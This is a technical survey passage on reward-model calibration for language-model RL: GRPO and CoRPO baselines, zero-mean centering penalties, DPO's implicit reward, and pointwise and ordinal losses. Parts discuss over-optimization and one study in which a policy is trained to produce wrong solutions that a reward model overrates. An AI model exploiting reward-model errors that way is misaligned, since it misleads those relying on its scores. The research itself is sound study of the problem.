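CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalization, and argue that GRPO concentrates too much probability on a narrow set of solutions. The pattern fits that explanation, but the differences are small. The math test had 157 items and the coding test 196, so the gains in pass@16 on the unfamiliar subject are about two items in one case and one in the other. Of the two gains in mean@16, only the coding verifier's is more than a fraction of a point.

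The results are more informative about training than about final accuracy. The share of CoRPO's samples that used the group mean as their baseline rose from about 30% at the start of training to about 80% at the end. CoRPO was also slower to improve on hard coding items. Halfway through training, its pass@16 was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO had risen to 80.9% and GRPO had fallen to 81.7%.

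The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing the threshold. The researchers knew which answer was correct and built the rewards so that zero separated right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer whose reward model has an arbitrary zero would have to find the threshold some other way. Garg and colleagues call the choice "inherently open", since CoRPO is meant for poorly calibrated rewards. They suggest a value near the cutoff that a calibrated reward would have, and near the policy's average reward on tasks of medium difficulty. These two values may differ, and the second reflects how the policy performs rather than what counts as acceptable.

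The trained verifiers' ratings also had no fixed zero point, because the reward depended only on the difference between two ratings. Ratings of 1 and 2 earned the same reward as ratings of −2 and −1. To stabilize the scale, the researchers added a small number of training examples in which the verifier rated a single answer.

### A fixed baseline that lowered accuracy

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that methods like GRPO should use rankings within the group instead of absolute scores. In an ablation that changed only the baseline, they replaced GRPO's group mean with a fixed value of 0.5 and used a fixed value of 1 for their own ranking method. They report a significant drop in performance, with unstable truncation rates (how often responses hit the length limit) and falling accuracy late in training. They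 show these results only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to state.

The two results don't conflict directly, because GRPO's rewards in the ablation were binary, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of G answers are correct, the mean reward is k/G, and a wrong answer's advantage is −k/G, which is never positive. So the error that CoRPO fixes can't occur. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves the stronger result that, with binary rewards, GRPO's update always points from the incorrect answers toward the correct ones, unless all the answers are correct or all are wrong, in which case it is zero.

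With no such error to fix, a baseline of 0.5 only brings its side effects:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages with the group mean | Advantages with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all 0 | all −0.5 |
| 1 | correct 0.875, wrong −0.125 | correct 0.5, wrong −0.5 |
| 7 | correct 0.125, wrong −0.875 | correct 0.5, wrong −0.5 |
| 8 | all 0 | all 0.5 |

On hard prompts, training now mostly pushes the policy away from what it sampled, without a correct answer to move toward. On easy prompts, it keeps reinforcing answers that are already reliable. Either could plausibly make training unstable, and the ablation doesn't separate their effects.

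CoRPO's baseline would have only the first effect. With a floor of 0.5, it would equal the fixed baseline when fewer than half the answers are correct and the group mean otherwise. The ablation is therefore a reason to worry about CoRPO on hard prompts with binary rewards, but it doesn't test the graded rewards that Garg and colleagues designed the method for.

There is another reason to doubt that a higher baseline helps on hard prompts with binary rewards. Garg and colleagues also justify the floor by noting that a small group's mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group. But *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that on hard prompts, the groups that produce updates have means that are too high on average, because groups without a correct answer produce no update. If the policy is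 right 10% of the time, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.9, but in groups of eight it averages about 0.79. A floor of 0.5 would reduce it further, to 0.5.

### Binary rewards and their cost

Binary rewards prevent bad answers from getting positive advantages in all-bad groups, but the policy then learns almost nothing from those groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) gives the chance that all k rewards in a group are equal as p^k + (1 − p)^k, if every prompt has the same success rate p. For p = 0.02 and groups of eight, this is again 85%, nearly all of it from groups in which every answer fails. A KL penalty may still change the policy a little on these prompts, even when every advantage is zero.

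Groups with a single correct answer have a different problem. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one correct answer among eight gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, while each wrong answer gets about −0.4. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lucky guess gets the same large advantage as an answer reached by sound reasoning. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives both the same reward.

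Niu and colleagues try to learn from all-failed groups by adding a small bonus for rank to the binary reward. In a group of four failures, ranked by a reward model, their formula gives rewards of about 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. The mean is 0.052, so the two best failures would have positive advantages, the error that Garg and colleagues describe. To limit this, Niu and colleagues cap the advantage of any incorrect answer at 0.001, so the better failures gain almost nothing while the worse ones keep their negative advantages. The two papers disagree about baselines, but both use a correctness label to stop training from rewarding failures.

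For open-ended writing, where no such label exists, Niu and colleagues use rank alone. The best response in a group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0, even if all of them are poor. Training on ranks instead of raw scores still raised the policy's average on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that another model grades, from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with a second. These averages don't show what the policy learned from prompts on which every draft was bad.

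## Constraining the expected reward to zero

CoRPO's floor and a threshold for abstaining both require a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. The easiest remedy is to require that the scores average zero. This takes no new labels, because a developer can subtract a constant after training or add a centering penalty to the loss. A score of zero then means average, and the methods differ in which responses they average over.

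### Subtracting the mean after training

The simplest method is to compute the trained reward model's mean score on a chosen set of responses and subtract it from every score, without changing the model's training. OpenAI did this in three early projects, each with a different set of responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used samples from the starting language model and also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the human-written summaries in its dataset, and the InstructGPT team used its labelers' demonstrations. *Reward Modeling*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the open-source training library TRL, describes subtracting the average score as a common way to get a mean of zero.

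A score of zero means average for whichever set the developer centers on. Suppose that human-written summaries average 1.8 and the starting model's samples average 0.6. A summary with a raw score of 1.2 then gets −0.6 if the developer centers on the human summaries and 0.6 if on the samples. Both scores are correct, because the summary is worse than a typical human one and better than a typical sample, but neither determines whether it is acceptable.

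Subtracting the same constant from every reward score doesn't change how responses compare or the ideal result of reinforcement learning. It mainly makes the scores easier to combine with fixed rewards. For example, if the training code gives every malformed response a reward of −1, this is a punishment only when ordinary responses score above −1. Scores near zero can also make training less noisy.

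The subtraction also leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. In the earlier example, the two responses to prompt A scored 3.1 and 2.1, and the two to prompt B scored −0.4 and −1.4. The mean of all four is 0.85, so the shifted scores are 2.25, 1.25, −1.25 and −2.25. A's responses now look good and B's look bad only because of prompt offsets that the comparisons did not determine.

### A penalty that ensembles needed

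Eisenstein and colleagues removed the offsets prompt by prompt because they wanted to reduce over-optimization with an ensemble of five reward models. Combining the models' scores with a cautious rule, such as taking the median or the minimum, should limit the damage if one model overrates an odd response. But such a rule compares scores across models, and each model may have its own offset for the prompt.

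In the following example, models 1 and 2 score response P higher than response Q, and model 3 scores Q slightly higher than P. The "centered" columns show each score minus that model's average for the prompt.

| | P, raw | Q, raw | P, centered | Q, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | −4.5 | −4.0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | −4.5 | −4.0 | −0.25 | −1.0 |
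| Median | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.42 | −0.42 |

The raw minimum repeats model 3's scores because model 3 has the lowest offset, so it picks Q even though the other two models prefer P. The raw median repeats model 2's scores because model 2 has the middle offset. After centering, the minimum picks P because model 1's centered score for Q is very low. The mean doesn't need centering here, since averaging the offsets adds the same constant to both responses' scores.

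To remove the offsets during training, Eisenstein and colleagues added a centering penalty to the pairwise loss. Written as a loss to be minimized, it is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, such as 0.5 and −0.5, and it grows with the square of their sum.

Their paper prints the formula differently. It adds the squared sum to the average log-probability of the annotators' choices, which training should maximize. Maximizing that expression would push the sum away from zero, because raising both scores in every pair by the same amount leaves the log-probability unchanged and can make the squared sum arbitrarily large. The plus sign looks like a misprint, since the surrounding text describes pulling the sum toward zero. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists the papers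 behind TRL's features, gives the formula with a minus sign before the penalty.

The researchers trained with comparisons on two tasks, dialogue and TL;DR (a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries), and set η to 0.01 for both. For a third task, factual accuracy, they trained on labels for single examples, which leave no offset to remove.

They don't report a run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Their comparison of combination rules gives a hint, since some rules depend on centering and the mean doesn't. For each TL;DR post, they had an ensemble pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model then compared the pick with a summary from the starting policy. With their largest ensemble members, pretrained from different random seeds, the pick won on the following shares of posts:

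| Rule for combining the scores | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% |
| Median | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 88.3% |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |

The best rule is the one that would have worked without centering. The penalty may well have kept the other rules from doing much worse, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Their figures also suggest that centering on the training pairs doesn't center the scores of other responses. Single samples from the starting policy scored between 0.59 and 0.79 on average, depending on the task and the size of the reward models. This makes sense on the dialogue task, because the researchers had fine-tuned the policy on the preferred responses, which tend to score above zero when the penalty centers each pair at zero.

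On TL;DR, the reward models' scores differ even in sign. The larger model, trained on the same data as the smaller ones, gave average scores between −0.71 and −0.97 to policies trained with the strongest KL penalty, which should have stayed close to the starting policy. Since reinforcement learning is meant to raise the score, the larger model would probably have scored the starting policy no higher. The smaller models scored it at 0.60 to 0.79. The centering penalty constrains scores only on the training pairs, so two centered models can still give quite different scores on other responses.

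### The option in training libraries

TRL users can turn on the same penalty by setting center_rewards_coefficient. The August 2026 version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* still lists the penalty as off by default and recommends a coefficient of 0.01, the value used in the original experiments. EasyDeL, another training library, has a setting with the same name.

TRL's documentation motivates the penalty by noting that adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change any preference probability. Subtracting a number from all rewards after training would set that constant just as well, but the penalty applies to each pair separately, so it also affects how rewards differ between prompts.

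### How the penalty changes the scores

Write d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) for the gap between the two scores and s = r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) for their sum. The scores are then (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ(d) + ηs².

The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the second depends only on their sum. If both scores can vary freely, the penalty therefore makes the best sum zero without changing the best gap. Prompt A's scores of 3.1 and 2.1 become 0.5 and −0.5.

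Any positive η leads to this result eventually, because the pairwise loss doesn't depend on the sum, but the size of η affects how quickly it happens. For prompt A the sum is 5.2, so with η = 0.01 the penalty is 0.27, close to the pairwise loss of 0.31. The penalty pushes each score down with a slope of 2 × 0.01 × 5.2, or about 0.10, while the pairwise loss pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.27. Once the sum has fallen to 1, the penalty's slope is only 0.02. Developers often train a reward model for one pass through the data, so part of the offset may remain.

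With three or more responses to a prompt, the penalty also shrinks the gaps. Take K responses whose scores have mean m and variance V. Averaged over all pairs, the squared sum is

4m² + [2(K − 2)/(K − 1)] V.

The first term pulls the mean toward zero. The second pulls the scores toward one another, and it disappears only when K = 2. Its coefficient is 1 for three responses and 1.75 for nine, and it approaches 2 as K grows. The case of three responses shows why the scores are pulled together. If the best response's score is the opposite of both the middle one's and the worst one's, then the middle and worst scores must be equal. All three pairwise sums can therefore be zero only if all three scores are zero.

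For example, suppose annotators' preferences among three responses match scores of 1, 0 and −1 exactly. With η = 0.01, the penalized loss is lowest at scores of about 0.95, 0 and −0.95. With η = 0.1, it is lowest at about 0.70, 0 and −0.70, and the predicted chance that the best response beats the middle one falls from 73% to 67%. So the recommended value shrinks the scores only slightly, but a much larger one would make the reward model noticeably underconfident.

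Some shrinkage can be useful, because the pairwise loss alone gives an infinite best-fitting score to a response that wins every comparison. The penalty makes the best-fitting scores finite when there are three or more responses and every pair is compared, but not when there is only a single pair, because scores such as 50 and −50 sum to zero and so aren't penalized. A developer who wants to center the scores without shrinking the gaps between them can penalize the squared mean of all K scores instead of the squared sum of each pair.

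Even in a dataset with one pair per prompt, the penalty probably still shrinks the gaps somewhat. The calculation for a single pair assumes that the model can adjust the two scores separately from everything else. But a network that generalizes has to give similar responses similar scores, regardless of which responses they were paired with. If the two responses in a pair are independent samples, the squared sum averages 4m² + 2V, the same as in the formula for very large K. With η = 0.01, the effect should again be small.

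### Good pairs and bad pairs get the same scores

The penalty makes zero the middle of each pair, whatever the quality of the responses. Suppose that one prompt asks for a summary of a letter and both summaries are good. Another asks for a child's dose of a medicine and both answers are dangerous. Annotators prefer one response to the other 3 to 1 in each pair. The gap that fits these preferences is log 3, or 1.10, and the penalty places the two scores symmetrically around zero:

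| Prompt | Response | Acceptable? | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize this letter | preferred | yes | 0.55 |
| Summarize this letter | other | yes | −0.55 |
| What dose is safe for this child? | preferred | no | 0.55 |
| What dose is safe for this child? | other | no | −0.55 |

A system that answers whenever the score is above zero would return a dangerous dose and withhold a good summary. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because at any threshold the system treats the better dangerous answer the same as the better summary.

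The zero-mean penalty is like grading on a curve with each prompt as its own class, and it can also remove information that the reward model had. A network that has learned to mark down factual errors would tend to give low scores to two dangerous answers to the same prompt. When the penalty is added, training also encourages it to recognize the kind of question that attracts errors and raise the score of every response to it.

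Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, described earlier, suggest that this loss is real. Removing most of each prompt's level made selection across prompts worse for all six reward models. Their subtraction removed the prompt levels much more thoroughly than a penalty with η = 0.01 is likely to, so the penalty may do less harm. They didn't test the penalty, though, so this is only an extrapolation.

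Removing the levels may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a conservative ensemble, which is only used to choose among responses to one prompt. Without a common center, the ensemble's minimum and median can be badly misleading. But the penalty is counterproductive for filtering responses across prompts or deciding whether to answer, because it removes the levels those uses need.

### When each pair has one right and one wrong answer

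The middle of the pair is a sensible boundary in the special case where one response is correct and the other is incorrect. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, used the same penalty to train a reward model for math, and call the combination the Center-Regularized Bradley–Terry loss, or Center BT. They sampled several solutions to each problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, so zero falls between the two in every training pair.

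The reward model, built on the open 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, gave the correct solution the higher score in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. The scores of correct and incorrect solutions formed two well-separated groups. On pairs built from MATH-500, its accuracy was 81.37%, compared with 72.67% for GPT-4.1 as a judge and 48.45% for Qwen3-4B before this training.

Di and colleagues credit the penalty with improving the separation. Their results don't establish this, because they report neither the coefficient nor a model trained without the penalty. The accuracy figures can't support the claim, since shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount never changes which is higher. The improvement over the untrained Qwen3-4B could come entirely from the pairwise loss. The penalty may still have helped put scores for different problems on a common scale, so that the scores of correct solutions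 to one problem didn't overlap with those of incorrect solutions to another.

Zero separates correct solutions from wrong ones here mostly because of how the researchers built the pairs. They checked every solution against a known answer, so the preferred solution was always correct and the rejected one always wrong. With such pairs, the loss raises the scores of correct solutions above zero and lowers those of wrong ones below it, much as labels on single responses would. If they had paired two wrong solutions and asked which was better argued, the penalty would have given one of them a positive score.

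If the sampled solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, the problem produces no pairs, so the reward model never trains on an all-wrong set. It may still give every solution in such a set a negative score if the errors resemble those it has seen, but training includes no test of this.

The level of the scores mattered when Di and colleagues next trained a policy to write solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer, as difficult negative examples for other models. They clipped the reward model's score to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounded it to one of eleven values and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A well-formed wrong solution got 1 point plus half the rescaled score, plus a bonus for the quality of its reasoning. A well-formed correct solution got only the bonus, and a malformed solution got −1.

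An offset would not cancel in this design, even though the policy was trained with GRPO, because raising every score for a problem would increase the rewards of wrong solutions but not those of correct ones. A large offset would also erase differences between scores by pushing them past the limit. For example, a shift of 3 would raise scores of 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 5 and 6, all of which would be capped at 3.5. Some form of centering was therefore sensible here, regardless of its effect on the separation.

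The separation failed for most of the trained policy's wrong solutions, which scored above zero, whereas ordinary wrong solutions mostly scored below it. In one example, the policy's wrong solution scored 3.34, a correct solution to the same problem scored 3.21, and an ordinary wrong one scored −3.13. Di and colleagues compared the groups using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount that one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The distance from the correct solutions was 3.70 for ordinary wrong solutions and 1.12 for the policy's wrong solutions.

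This is a hard test because the policy was trained to earn high scores for wrong answers. But training any policy against a reward model pushes it toward responses that the reward model overrates, so a zero point that works on ordinary samples can fail on the responses that training produces.

### One mean for the whole dataset

Requiring a mean of zero over the whole dataset is a weaker condition than requiring it for each prompt. It leaves the differences between prompts in place, so a model that has learned useful levels keeps them. It also keeps useless levels. Take the good summaries and the dangerous doses again, with two different sets of offsets:

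| Response | Scores if the summaries' offset is 1 and the doses' is −1 | Scores if the offsets are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Good summary, preferred | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| Good summary, other | 0.45 | −1.55 |
| Dangerous dose, preferred | −0.45 | 1.55 |
| Dangerous dose, other | −1.55 | 0.45 |

Both sets of scores average zero over the four responses and fit the comparisons equally well, so a constraint on the overall mean can't distinguish between them. With a threshold of zero, however, the scores in the middle column give four right decisions and those in the last column give four wrong ones. A real network is more likely to produce the middle column because it shares features between prompts, but this sharing can't be relied on.

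The zero also depends on the mix of responses in the dataset, even if the reward model and the standard of quality stay the same. Suppose acceptable responses average 1 and unacceptable ones average −1. If 80% of the dataset is acceptable, the mean is 0.6, and subtracting it moves the group averages to 0.4 and −1.6. Many acceptable responses slightly below their group's average then get negative scores. If only 20% is acceptable, the mean is −0.6 and the group averages move to 1.6 and −0.4, so many unacceptable responses get positive scores.

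One can also apply the constraint during training, using the responses in each batch (the examples processed in one training step). *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which pulls the total of the scores in a batch toward zero. The method is meant to prevent over-optimization, not to give zero a meaning. The paper attributes over-optimization mainly to excessive spread in the size of the network's internal vectors, and uses the constraint to limit extreme scores.

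A batch penalty lies between the per-pair and the dataset-wide versions. Let s be the sum of the two scores in a pair, as before, and suppose that each batch contains B pairs drawn at random. The squares that the penalties act on then have these averages:

- for one pair, (mean of s)² + (variance of s)
- for the average of s over a batch, (mean of s)² + (variance of s)/B

The variance includes the differences between prompts, so the per-pair penalty works against these differences as strongly as against the overall mean. With 64 pairs in a batch, a penalty on the squared batch total works against them only 1/64 as strongly, relative to its pull on the mean. With large batches, the penalty therefore comes close to only fixing a single constant, while with very small ones, scores begin to measure quality relative to other responses to the same prompt.

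### Measuring from a reference response

Instead of an average, a developer can use a particular response as the zero point. The score of y relative to a reference response y_ref is

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

The offset C(x) appears in both terms and cancels, so relative scores have a definite value for every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the relative score is the probability that an annotator prefers y to the reference.

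Suppose prompt A's reference scores 2.6. The responses with raw scores of 3.1 and 2.1 have relative scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and their chances of beating the reference are 62% and 38%. If prompt B's reference scores −2.4, the responses at −0.4 and −1.4 have relative scores of 2 and 1, and their chances are 88% and 73%. B's responses have lower raw scores than A's, but they are more likely to beat their reference.

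The InstructGPT team also used human-written responses, but subtracted a single average score over all demonstrations, which leaves each prompt's offset in place. Subtracting the score of each prompt's own demonstration would have removed the offsets.

The win rates that Eisenstein and colleagues report are also relative to a reference, a response from the starting policy to the same prompt. When a single small reward model picked the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, the larger model gave the picks an average score of −0.24, but it scored them above the starting policy's summaries on 68.5% of posts. The win rate directly measures whether the selection helped, so it is a better guide than the negative average.

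How well a relative score measures absolute quality depends on the reference. If an expert has written an acceptable answer to each prompt, a response that annotators reliably prefer to it is probably acceptable too, but a response that loses to it may also be acceptable. If the reference comes from a weak model, beating it is weak evidence that a response is good. A deployed system also receives new prompts for which nobody has written a reference, and if a trusted answer were available, the system could return it.

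Using a single reference response also adds noise. If the reward model overrates the reference by half a point, every other response to that prompt scores half a point too low.

### Measuring from the policy's own scores

The developer can get references from the policy itself by sampling many responses from the starting policy, scoring them and taking a quantile, such as the score that 90% of them fall below. Subtracting this quantile also removes C(x), because an offset shifts the quantile and the scores by the same amount. With the 90% quantile, a positive result means the response scores in the top 10% of what the starting policy would produce for this prompt.

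Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a reference value r_ref(x) in this way and then apply a further transformation:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The transformed reward flattens out above the reference. Raising a response from 2 points below the reference to the reference increases u by 1.43, but raising it from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11. The policy therefore gains more from improving poor responses than from improving good ones, and it also gains less from exploiting the reward model's errors at high scores.

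When a developer adds up rewards for several qualities, the transformation also keeps a high score on one quality from cancelling an equally low score on another. Suppose a response is 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 4 points below it for harmlessness. Its plain relative scores add up to 0, the same as for a response that equals the reference on both. The transformed rewards add up to −4.04 for the first response and −1.39 for the second. Under the model's assumptions, this sum is the log of the probability that the response beats the reference on both qualities, if the two outcomes are independent.

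The choice of reference matters more with the log σ transform than with plain subtraction. Under a KL penalty, adding a constant to the raw reward doesn't change the best policy. But log σ is nonlinear, so shifting r_ref changes the differences between transformed rewards, and therefore the best policy.

A quantile is still a relative standard. Suppose that only 2% of the starting policy's responses to a hard prompt are acceptable. Even if the reward model ranks these highest, 80% of the responses above the 90% quantile are unacceptable. On an easy prompt where 95% of responses are acceptable, 94% of those below the same quantile would be acceptable even with a perfect ranking. The threshold is too lenient for the hard prompt and too strict for the easy one. A low quantile would suit the easy prompt better, but it would accept almost every response to the hard one.

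### The built-in zero of DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gets its zero point without any penalty or reference response. It trains the policy directly on comparisons and has no separate reward model. The loss, as Di and colleagues state it, is the pairwise loss with the score replaced by

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

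where π is the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. This expression is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

An ordinary score can move freely up or down, but probabilities have to add up to 1. This fixes the offset. The earlier formula for the best policy was π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Solving it for the implicit reward gives

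r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

So DPO in effect sets the prompt offset to −β log Z(x). Adding a constant to r for one prompt changes β log Z(x) by the same constant and leaves r̂ unchanged.

The mean of the implicit reward isn't exactly zero. Averaged over the starting policy's responses, it is

Σ π₀(y | x) · β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = −β KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where the sum runs over all responses and KL is the divergence between the two policies. A KL divergence is never negative, so this mean is at most zero, and it equals zero only if training has not changed the policy on that prompt. Averaged over the trained policy's responses instead, the implicit reward is β KL(π ‖ π₀), which is at least zero.

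In the example of the summaries and the doses, each prompt again has only two responses. With β = 1 and a starting policy that gives each response a probability of 0.5, a preference of 3 to 1 makes the best probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The implicit rewards are then log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. The gap is 1.10, as before, and the mean under the starting policy is −0.14. These values are the same for the good summaries and the dangerous doses, so zero doesn't mark a fixed level of quality in DPO, just as it doesn't with the centering penalty.

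With realistic policies, the sign is even less informative. A policy can give countless responses to a prompt, and the comparisons cover only two of them. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, so it doesn't change if training cuts both by the same factor and moves the lost probability to other responses. Suppose training multiplies the preferred response's starting probability by 0.3 and the other's by 0.1. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.20 and −2.30. The gap is still 1.10, but both rewards are negative, even if both responses are excellent.

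## Pointwise losses: learning from labels on single responses

With centering penalties, reference responses and DPO, the score's zero point depends on other responses to the prompt. A label on a single response can supply information that comparisons lack. If a nurse marks an answer about a child's dose as unsafe, that label doesn't depend on which other answers exist. The meaning of a score trained on such labels depends on the pointwise loss, and even more on what the labelers were asked.

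### Acceptable or unacceptable

The simplest label is 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for an unacceptable one, and the usual loss for it is the binary cross-entropy given earlier. Suppose that a response gets the label 1 with probability q. The average loss is then

−q log σ(r) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(r)).

Its slope with respect to r is σ(r) − q. Raising the score lowers the loss as long as σ(r) is below q, and increases it afterwards. The minimum is where σ(r) = q, which means

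r = log(q / (1 − q)).

So the best score is the log-odds that the response is acceptable. A score of zero means a 50% chance, 2.2 means 90%, and −2.2 means 10%, whatever the prompt. In the ideal case, the score is absolute in all three senses, because it can be compared across prompts, its sign is meaningful, and it can be converted into a probability.

In a pointwise loss, a constant added to every score no longer cancels. Suppose that reviewers accept one response to a prompt 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. The scores that minimize the pointwise loss are 2.20 and 0.41. The table shows how adding the same constant to both scores affects the average pointwise loss, and how it affects the pairwise loss if an annotator prefers the first response.

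| Constant added | Scores | Pairwise loss | Average pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.20 and −0.59 | 0.154 | 0.590 |
| 0 | 2.20 and 0.41 | 0.154 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 3.20 and 1.41 | 0.154 | 0.571 |

Most responses have only one label, so the network has to estimate q from similar responses. A score of 0.85, or a predicted probability of 70%, may therefore mean that reviewers disagree about the response, or that they would all agree but the model can't predict their verdict. The second is more likely for a mathematical proof, since the proof is either valid or not.

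A large network can also fit every training label exactly. The loss then keeps falling as the scores grow in magnitude, just as the pairwise loss does for a response that always wins, and the model ends up predicting 99.9% where 90% would be right. Training is meant to make the scores match the log-odds, but a developer still has to check this on new labels.

### Ratings

If reviewers give ratings, such as 1 to 5, the usual choice is the squared error (r − v)², where v is the rating. The average loss is lowest when the score equals the average rating the response would get. Suppose four reviewers give 5, 4, 4 and 3. The best score is 4, with an average loss of 0.5, while a score of 5 has an average loss of 1.5. Adding a constant c to the best score raises the average loss by c².

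A score of zero has no special meaning here because the scale starts at 1. The developer instead takes a threshold from the rating instructions, such as 4 if the instructions define 4 as "good enough to send".

An average rating may not show how often a response meets a given standard. If half the reviewers rate a response 5 and half rate it 1, it scores 3, the same as a response that everyone rates 3, but only the first response meets a standard of 4 for half the reviewers, while the second meets it for none. Squared error also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although reviewers may be far more reluctant to give a 5 than a 2.

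### Grades with learned boundaries

An ordinal model uses the order of the grades but doesn't assume that they are evenly spaced. It learns a score s for each response together with a set of cut-points, which are boundaries between neighboring grades and are the same for all responses. In the standard version, the ordered logit, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, take as their starting point, the probability of grade k or lower is

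P(grade ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s),

where ζ_k is the cut-point between grades k and k + 1. The probability of exactly grade k is the difference between two neighboring values of this formula, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual grade.

Suppose there are three grades, bad, passable and good, with cut-points at −1 and 2. A response that scores 1 is bad with probability σ(−2) = 0.12, passable with probability σ(1) − σ(−2) = 0.61, and good with the remaining 0.27. If "passable" is the minimum standard, the response meets it with probability 0.88. The log-odds of meeting it are 1 − (−1) = 2, the distance from the score to the lower cut-point. Binary cross-entropy is the special case with two grades and a single cut-point fixed at zero.

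If the response is passable, its loss is 0.49. Adding 1 to its score raises the loss to 0.79. Adding 1 to every score and to both cut-points leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is still arbitrary. This does no harm as long as the developer compares scores with the cut-points. Adding an offset to the scores for just one prompt would raise the loss, because all prompts share the same cut-points.

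The scale can run away, though. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example already lies between the right cut-points, multiplying all the scores and cut-points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. Suppose a passable response scores 0.5, between cut-points of −1 and 2:

| Multiplied by | Cut-points | Score | Probability of "passable" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.635 | 0.454 |
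| 2 | −2 and 4 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.100 |
| 4 | −4 and 8 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

No finite solution minimizes the loss, and in their experiments the cut-points kept growing. As the cut-points grow, every response stays within its grade, so the order and the boundaries remain right, but the probabilities become far too confident. To stop the growth, they add λ times the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss. Some mislabeled or ambiguous examples would also stop it, since the loss on an example outside its interval increases with the scale.

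The theorem and experiments concern graded comparisons, where annotators say that one response is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another. The score s in the formula is the difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and the cut-points separate strengths of preference. A prompt offset cancels in this difference, so the cut-points do not indicate whether either response is acceptable. The scaling argument also applies to grades for single responses, because the formula has the same form.

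One of their experiments tested whether a developer can add cut-points to a finished reward model. They trained models with three older losses for graded comparisons, froze them, and fitted cut-points to the score differences. On 448 test comparisons with seven possible labels, the best of these models predicted the exact label 16.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% for a model that learned its scores and cut-points together. A frozen comparison model would have a further problem with single-response grades, because its scores can be offset by a different amount on each prompt, and shared cut-points can't correct for that.

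### Tying scores to quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses labels for quality levels to anchor a model that still learns from comparisons. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) is a language model that predicts a grade from 1 to 9 for a response. Its next-token probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to add up to 1, form a distribution over grades, and the score is the mean. Training maximizes the probability that a grade drawn from the preferred response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the other response's.

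This loss doesn't determine how high the scores are overall, even though the scale has fixed ends. The loss is zero if the model puts all its probability on 9 for the preferred response and 8 for the other, but also if it does so on 2 and 1. When the probability is more spread out, training pushes the preferred response toward 9 and the other toward 1, even if both recommend a dangerous dose.

To fix this, the researchers label responses as good (grades 7–9), normal (4–6) or bad (1–3). The loss then gives credit only for grades in the region that matches each response's label. For two bad responses, grades of 3 and 1 get full credit, but 8 and 2 get none, even though they also rank the preferred response higher. When the two labels differ, all grades in the matching regions get the same credit, so the loss doesn't push the two grades further apart. The researchers therefore widen the set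 of grade combinations that count, and they call the procedure Region Flooding Tuning. It also accepts comparisons without quality labels, so a developer can label only part of the data.

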